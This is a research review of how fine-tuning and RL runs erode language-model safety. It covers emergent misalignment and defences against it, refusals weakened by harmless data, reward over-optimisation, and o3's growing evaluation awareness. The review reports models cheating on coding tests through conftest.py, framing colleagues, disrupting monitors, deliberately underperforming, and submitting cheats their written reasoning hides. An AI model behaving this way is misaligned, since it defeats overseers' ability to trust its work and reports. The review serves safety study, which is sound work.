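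Fine-tuning for one epoch on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice made 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21 percent. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers were incoherent. Across six training subjects, setting λ to 13,000 removed an average of 93 percent of the misalignment and about 4 percent of the trained behaviour.

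The features came from the financial model but also worked for health, law and other subjects. This suggests that different training data cause misalignment through partly the same mechanism. But Li and colleagues report that no general misalignment direction transfers between models trained on different data. The two findings may be compatible, because a set of 20 features can cover more than a single direction.

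In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment gradually returned with further epochs, even under strong penalties. After two epochs with λ at 3,000, about 32 percent of the answers were misaligned, more than after one epoch with the much weaker penalty of 1,000.

These longer runs also used a different learning rate, which stayed at half the usual peak instead of falling to zero. The two schedules have the same summed learning rate over the first epoch, but by the end of the second, the longer run's total is twice that of the shorter run. The longer run also had no phase of small updates and saw every example twice. The results therefore cannot separate the effects of repetition, additional updates and the missing decay.

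Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of the misaligned behaviour. The features might have changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on the right behaviour. Later layers, which the penalty does not reach, might have rebuilt the misaligned behaviour. Or the model might have come to use other features, in the same layer or earlier ones, that have the same effect.

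To test the role of later layers, they froze all layers after the 20th and repeated the training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it. They also took the misaligned model and, at every token it generated, replaced the activations of the 20th layer with those of the original model. None of its answers was then misaligned, so the harmful signal must have been present by that layer.

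A new search in this model found 20 other features that could steer it towards or away from misalignment. Their average effect was about 0.6 times that of the original set. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked both sets from the start, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer runs. This is good evidence that training had produced misalignment through features the original penalty didn't cover.

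The evidence that the features did not change meaning is weaker. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the layer's activations accurately, but that does not show that each feature kept the same meaning.

### KL penalties and mixed-in data

Two simpler defences do not require a search for features. One is the KL penalty, which other researchers used against forgetting, and the other is to mix ordinary helpful answers with the harmful ones during training. Kaczér and colleagues compared them on Qwen2.5-7B, adding 5 percent general data. They chose some of this data at random and some for the largest relative gap in loss between misaligned models and the aligned one. They removed refusals from the data chosen by loss gap because the refusals had made answers less coherent.

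The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage on the trained subject. A good defence lowers the first percentage without changing the second, because the model is still meant to learn the narrow task.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Random data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
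| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Both defences removed most of the general misalignment, but the KL penalty also suppressed much of the trained behaviour, which the selected data did not. After medical training, 10.6 percent of answers were incoherent with the selected data, compared with 0.5 percent with the KL penalty and 11.2 percent with no defence. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

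The KL penalty interfered more with learning a harmless task that contradicted the model's earlier training. Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model initially had little ability. The model scored 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it.

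The failure is understandable because they measured the KL divergence on the training examples, so the penalty opposed the changes the task required. Marek and colleagues measured theirs on separate replay text, which left their model free to change its outputs on the new task. The swapped signs are therefore evidence against applying a KL penalty to the training examples, not against KL penalties in general.

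Two further defences add the unwanted trait during training so that the weights do not have to learn it. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations cut general misalignment by 97 percent on average, but the same technique stopped a smaller model from improving at school mathematics with RL. Prompting the model to be evil was less effective for the 7-billion-parameter model, which still gave misaligned answers 9.8 percent of the time after training on the medical data.

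These experiments provide little evidence about how long a defence lasts, because they compare methods rather than lengths of training. However, Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a small amount of further training without the KL penalty is enough for misalignment to spread again. A developer who releases the weights cannot prevent such training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, but they did not compare it with mixed-in data.

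### Whether a clean test proves a clean model

A defence can also change where misalignment appears without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, the model passed the usual test questions but often gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string. Qureshi describes a related experiment in a write-up of a podcast with Evans. The training data mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal ones, and the model behaved normally in general but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

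This is a serious concern for mixed-in data, the defence that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. General examples may teach the model to behave well only on prompts that resemble them. Kaczér and colleagues tested general questions and questions on the trained subject, where the bad behaviour remained by design. They do not report results for prompts in between, such as a question about friendship that mentions a hospital. Their selected data might still prevent conditional misalignment, but we cannot tell from low scores on general questions.

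Taking more samples would not solve the problem. If a model gives 720 independent answers and none is misaligned, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.42 percent (3 divided by 720, a standard approximation for a 95 percent bound). That bound does not cover prompts that contain an untested cue. The same limit applies to the safe checkpoints in an early-stopping experiment, and Qwen3-235B, whose training was stopped early, relapsed under hostile prompts.

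Measuring a model's internal activations may reveal misalignment that a set of questions misses. Wang and colleagues report that they could sometimes use their "toxic persona" feature to predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in sampled answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven alignment-related traits during training, each represented by a direction in the model's activations, and reports better detection than traditional methods.

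The longer BLOCK-EM runs show how such a monitor could fail. The penalty on the 20 chosen features stayed near zero throughout, so anyone watching only those features would have missed the return of misalignment. However, that penalty was part of the loss, so training pushed the model away from these features and towards other ways of producing the same behaviour. A monitor that is not part of the loss doesn't create this pressure, so it may stay reliable for longer.

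### Different pretraining checkpoints

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on exactly when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo3, an open model series, on the same insecure code. They measured how much this changed the probability of choosing a misaligned answer. Fine-tuning raised that probability for some checkpoints and slightly lowered it for others, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly as pretraining went on.

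Wen and colleagues found similar swings in tests without fine-tuning. In one test, the worked examples in the prompt had answers that happened to count upwards (1, 2, 3), and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the count. OLMo3-32B was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, never after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable, so a developer would have had no obvious warning.

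They suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited room in the model, and that the most recent pretraining data may determine which one prevails. Random noise in individual updates is an unlikely cause of the swings, because a single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. For emergent misalignment, they conjecture that the internal link between insecure code and a bad persona may break and recover during pretraining.

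The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of ordinary post-training. Wen and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same 50,000 examples, of which 1,000 concerned safety, and then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the harmful opening of the model's answer. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53 percent for robustness, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored only 21 percent. They had picked these two because one did especially well and the other especially badly on the earlier tests, so neighbouring checkpoints may usually differ less. Still, a stopping point that was safe for one version of a model may not be safe for the next, even with the same fine-tuning data and schedule.

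## Harmless data and weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contain no flaws like insecure code or reckless medical advice. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on datasets of everyday tasks, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the percentage of answers with the worst score.

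| Model | Training data | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Adding 250 examples of refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1 percent).

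The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, but training for more epochs did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting also makes a model worse at writing harmful answers. If they are right, the harmfulness rate depends on both whether the model refuses and whether it can still answer.

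### One, three and five epochs

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from the Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For training data, they checked 1,000 everyday English questions and answers for harmful content and translated them into eight other languages. They trained separate models on each language with LoRA, using three random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. They used a language model to judge whether each answer complied.

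The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that three of the models complied with, before training and after one epoch. Hawkins and colleagues made the requests in both English and the language of the training data.

| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Training-language requests, before | Training-language requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
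| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
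| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Gemma-3-1B lost most of its refusals after training, while Qwen3-0.6B refused few requests to begin with and complied less afterwards. The larger models usually changed less, but testing only in English could miss a serious change. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many Portuguese requests, but its compliance with English requests did not rise in the same way.

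Hawkins and colleagues repeated every run with three epochs. Compliance with English requests rarely changed much from the one-epoch level, so most of the damage came in the first epoch, which had only 1,000 examples, compared with roughly 50,000 in Alpaca. When requests were in the training language, three epochs lowered compliance in some models, including Qwen3-0.6B. In a smaller set of runs with five epochs, compliance often fell to zero. Hawkins and colleagues think these models had lost capability.

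Smaller updates did less damage over the same number of epochs, as in the slow GPT-4o run on insecure code. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor, which was 8 in these runs. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced it to 2, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1 percent of English requests after one epoch on English data, instead of 65.5 percent. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 35.0 percent, almost the same as before training.

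### Refusal and inability

A fall to zero compliance with harmful requests would be a recovery of safety only if the model had started refusing them again while still answering harmless ones. Suppose a model complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests and 95 of 100 harmless ones, and further training reduces the 60 to 5. If it still answers 95 harmless requests, it has learned to refuse harmful ones. If it now answers only 8, it has probably either lost the ability to answer anything or begun to refuse indiscriminately. Reading some of its responses would distinguish these last two cases.

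Hawkins and colleagues compared how often models complied with harmful requests and with ordinary requests from the Alpaca family. After one epoch of fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with far more harmful requests, while its compliance with harmless ones barely changed, so its refusals had weakened. Qwen3-0.6B complied less with both, which suggests that the model was breaking down. A stricter comparison would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the 250 in the XSTest benchmark, because a model may refuse these while still answering ordinary questions.

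A model's harm score can also rise because the model has become less able to answer properly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models for five epochs on each of five harmless datasets. One of these, ARC, consists of science questions with single-letter answers. Models trained on it often answered harmful requests with a letter too, and Llama Guard, Meta's harmful-content classifier, labelled many of these answers unsafe. The share of answers it labelled unsafe rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B.

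A broken model can therefore look safe to one judge and dangerous to another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the training task. A model that answers open questions with a meaningless letter might still choose a harmful option in a multiple-choice test.

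In their other runs, harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the trained task kept rising. After training on GSM8K, the most accurate checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9 percent of the requests, up from 5.1 percent before training. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. These models were trained to write out full solutions, so the single-letter problem probably doesn't explain the later fall. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

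The learning-rate schedule is one possible cause. The tested checkpoints came from runs in which the learning rate fell steadily to the end, so the later epochs also had the smallest updates. Hawkins and colleagues used a constant rate, which may help explain why their five-epoch models collapsed.

The results also depend on how harmfulness is measured. After five epochs on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of clearly malicious requests. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the compliance rate measured by SORRY-Bench's own judge rose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper, also reports surprising variation after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference of a few points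 between two epochs is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with various learning rates and batch sizes, and trained longer when a setting slowed learning. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update and so acts like a larger batch.

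Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced harmful answers. The best settings cut the harm rate from 15.96 to 4.62 percent after training on Dolly, and from 18.46 to 8.08 percent after training on Alpaca. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 with Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca. These differences are hard to interpret because the paper also gives the Dolly model's original score as 3.88.

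Joshi and colleagues' tool-use model forgot less when they reduced both the batch size and the learning rate. The lower learning rate may have outweighed the effect of the smaller batch, so their finding may not contradict the batch-size result.

The effect of extra epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the harm rate stayed high however long training lasted, but at a lower rate it fell from 15.56 to 8.56 percent with more epochs, and the model remained about as helpful. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why extra epochs made little difference in the 2023 experiments. But the 2023 paper describes its epoch comparison as using the standard settings, which for Llama meant the lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the explanation does not fully fit.

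Their measure counts an answer as safe only if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Meaningless text therefore counts as harmful, so an inability to answer coherently is unlikely to explain this fall. The measure can also count harmful answers as safe, because a model can refuse and then help anyway. In an example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1-8B says it cannot fulfil a request to destroy evidence of a murder and then offers cleaning tips.

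Good settings reduced the damage in other models but did not eliminate it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered after training on Dolly, followed by the score on harmless prompts (higher is better).

| Model | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 / 80.5 | 4.6 / 74.8 | 2.5 / 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 / 88.6 | 13.3 / 80.0 | 3.1 / 87.6 |
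| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 / 82.9 | 18.3 / 77.6 | 1.5 / 78.6 |

With the best settings, all three models also did worse on harmless prompts, by 5 to 9 points. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer, but most of it does not, because the falls on harmful requests were much larger. On requests worded to get past refusals, even these models gave harmful answers 49 to 67 percent of the time, though some of that weakness may predate fine-tuning.

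The last column shows a method that Kim and colleagues propose, a running average of the weights:

average at step t = η · average at step t−1 + (1 − η) · weights at step t

The best reported balance is at η = 0.25, but the formula does not explain why the method works so well. The original model's share of the average falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, leaving only 0.1 percent after five steps. If training continues from the average each time, the effect is roughly the same as lowering the learning rate by 25 percent, which also seems too small a change to explain the results. The software may differ from the printed formula, so the results are better evidence that the damage can be avoided than that this average prevents it.

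The training data also affects how much safety a model loses. Kim and colleagues found no harmful answers after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and a rate of 0.19 percent with 50,000. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that the training objective also affects safety, based on a comparison of six objectives, including ordinary SFT, with the data, model and optimisation held fixed.

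### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a hypothesis that would explain why refusals can disappear so early in fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, a refusal is the natural continuation even for a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests, but to only 2.1 to 16.4 percent when the researchers began its answers with a refusal phrase.

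They also measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They suggest that models seldom learn to refuse partway through an answer because people do not write examples of this and RL seldom produces them.

If the opening of an answer determines the rest, a small change in how a model opens its answers can make harmful answers much more common. Suppose a model opens 99 percent of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and harmless training lowers this to 80 percent. If two thirds of the other answers are harmful, the harm rate rises from 0.7 to 13 percent, even though the model continues from each opening as it did before. Instruction data could have this effect because the answers in it usually begin by helping. The hypothesis could also explain why later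 epochs often add little harm, since the openings may already have changed.

The most direct evidence on how quickly fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from harmful training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on such data, its harm rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six updates, and the loss, the gradient and the change in output probabilities were all largest at the first tokens of the answers. Harmless data may work differently. A model already opens its answers to harmless questions helpfully, so the loss on the first tokens need not be high, and the change has to spread from harmless requests to harmful ones. Qi and colleagues also found that limiting how much the first tokens' probabilities could change during training made deliberate attempts to remove refusals less effective, which suggests that those tokens affect more than the speed of the damage.

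Losing the refusal opening is not enough to make an answer harmful. The models trained on ARC learned a completely different opening, but they often produced a meaningless multiple-choice letter instead of harmful advice. The hypothesis does not explain why training on Hindi or Portuguese data weakened Gemma-3-1B's refusals in English more than training on English data did.

How far into an answer refusal training suppresses unsafe text depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that presents the examples in stages. Average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard version and 9.0 with the staged one. Refusals therefore don't have to be shallow, but this experiment did not test whether deeper ones remain after harmless fine-tuning.

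A model may also detect harm later in an answer but still not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer continues, and that they are easiest to detect when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The link between detecting harm and refusing may therefore be shallower than the detection itself.

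Other explanations do not depend on token position. When Kim and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared while helpfulness declined only slowly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for the new task and for safety partly oppose each other, so a step that improves performance on the task tends to weaken refusals. If the gradients continue to oppose each other, refusals should keep weakening as training continues, whereas the first-tokens hypothesis predicts a fast early loss. Testing refusals after each of the first few dozen updates on harmless data, and measuring the change at each token position, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

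## Long reinforcement-learning runs

The models fine-tuned on insecure code, medical advice and everyday instructions learned from fixed answers. A longer run of this kind can only move the model closer to text already in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which are scored. If the scoring has a flaw, such as a test that a program can skip, an answer that exploits the flaw also gets a high score, and the model writes more answers like it.

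A longer run gives the model more chances to produce an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward. Suppose a model does this once in 10,000 answers and each training step scores 1,024 answers. An exploiting answer will then appear about every ten steps, and rewarding it makes the next one more likely. The model may pick up a harmless stylistic habit this way, or it may learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and long runs can improve reasoning, but neither benefit protects a model from a flawed reward.

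### The peak in true reward

Developers often score answers with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is only a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained with RL to maximize such a proxy for a long time. Human judgements of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward.

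Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of the large model's comparisons. The researchers then used PPO to train a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of them. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. They describe the gold reward by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original (with the trained model first in the formula):

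gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The slope of this curve is α − β · ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its value there is β · d. To take invented numbers, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak comes at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is 20 and the gold reward is 1.79. At half that distance the gold reward is 1.52, and at twice the distance it is 1.10. At 2.7 times the distance it is back to zero, so the model is no better than before training.

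For any positive α and β, stopping at half the best distance loses 15 percent of the possible gain, while going twice as far loses 39 percent. A developer who does not know where the peak lies therefore has reason to stop early. Without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that pace held, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

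The peak depends on the quality of the reward model as well as on the length of the run. Gao and colleagues found that β fell as the reward model grew larger, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons led to substantially higher gold reward than one epoch on 2,000, while four epochs on 2,000 gave the same gold reward as one.

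Random errors in the proxy would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under fairly general assumptions they would not make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may give high scores to very long answers that people would dislike. This out-of-distribution failure happens in the reward model, and RL keeps moving the model being trained towards the answers that cause it.

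In these runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance. It only made the model settle at a shorter distance, much like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during the run and train a new reward model on them. If α and β stay the same and the distances of successive rounds add up, k rounds would move the peak in gold reward k times further out. The researchers did not test these assumptions.

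### Later tests of the law

The same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact curve.

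Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data it takes to support a given distance. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Beyond the point where K reaches about ln M, moving further from the original model brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

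Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, but plain ln M accounted for 99.0 percent, so the data barely distinguish the two. The researchers sampled answers from the original model and selected or reweighted them by proxy score, without any RL training. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement, so a developer cannot convert these figures into a number of RL steps.

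Both groups also treat the gold model's score as the true measure of quality. But a person may prefer an answer that only looks correct, and a longer run could exploit that weakness without lowering the gold reward.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers had described the cheats to the models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents used for earlier training, so the experiment gives no estimate of how long a model would take to start cheating without that information.

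In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The training tasks were programming-contest problems with three known ways to cheat. One used conftest.py, a file that Python's test software loads automatically. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests, even by cheating, and 1 point for writing its reasoning in the right format.

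In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, still learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the cheats, and the RL prompts did not mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

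The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in seven of the runs that learned to cheat. The runs with hints in the prompt are among the most misaligned of their kind. The general questions come from Betley and colleagues.

| Model | Source of hints | General questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
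| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | Documents | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

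The change is narrower than the averages suggest. In the most misaligned run, framing a colleague accounts for 84 percent of the total, and the two tests missing from the table contribute almost nothing. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating developed reliably during RL but did not consistently lead to misalignment. In some further runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned.

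Control runs, which used the same RL with the cheats disabled, help to separate the effect of a faulty reward from that of long training. After training on the documents, Olmo-32B was significantly more misaligned than its control, so the length of training alone does not explain the difference. The Olmo-7B control also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes the effect of cheating less certain for that model. Comparing Olmo-7B only with the original model would have made this drift look like an effect of the faulty reward.

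Training on the documents alone, before any RL, also made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not find this effect in their own model.

The results give little evidence about what happens when a model keeps cheating for a long time, because Golechha and colleagues usually tested a single checkpoint, chosen just after cheating had peaked. They report misalignment throughout training for only one run. A model can also stop cheating during training after learning to do it, as happened in one Olmo-32B run.

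Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it cheated. With a stronger KL penalty, Olmo-32B more often reasoned honestly about the problem and then submitted a cheat it had not mentioned. The researchers suspect this is also why those runs showed less misalignment, since a model that cheats without reasoning about it may only have memorised the trick.

One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Similarly, training on insecure code written for teaching caused little misalignment on ordinary questions. But when Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment. A reader pointed out that this seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, and the researchers agreed with the reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw a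 conclusion.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied models whose training did not include planted cheats. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. They found that RL training for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this, while a larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect.

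### Evaluation awareness in o3

Some changes over a long RL run do not involve successful cheating. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a part of its RL run that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training.

Researchers tested checkpoints from the run on scenarios where a model could misbehave, for example by falsifying a log or claiming to have completed an impossible coding task. The share of answers whose written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during the run, although the training included no alignment scenarios. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

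The researchers also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it even though the scenario does not mention this. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because the reasoning stayed about the same length in the log scenario. The model seems to have become more inclined to bring up grading or monitoring, but it did not get significantly better at telling real conversations from tests when asked directly.

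Whether evaluation awareness rose over training depended on the incentives. It rose in a scenario where the model learns that it is in an evaluation and that a high score will block its deployment, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, so this case differs from over-optimisation of a faulty reward. The model often misbehaved in the scenarios, but it did not show the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment. In one scenario, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended close to where it had started. Thinking about a grader can raise the score even when the reward is sound, for example by prompting a model to check that its program would pass tests it cannot see. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that long RL may favour metagaming for this reason. They have no control run in which such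 reasoning could not raise the score, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that, as capabilities-focused RL went on, a model increasingly favoured hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

The effect of later safety training varied by scenario. Between the late RL checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the scenario where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model in the log scenario stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down.

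### Words that change their meaning

The language of o3's reasoning also shifted during the run. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to a grader or monitor outside the scenario. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for many things connected with evaluation or deception. It used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios studied most closely. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadows", sometimes appeared in passages that made little sense.

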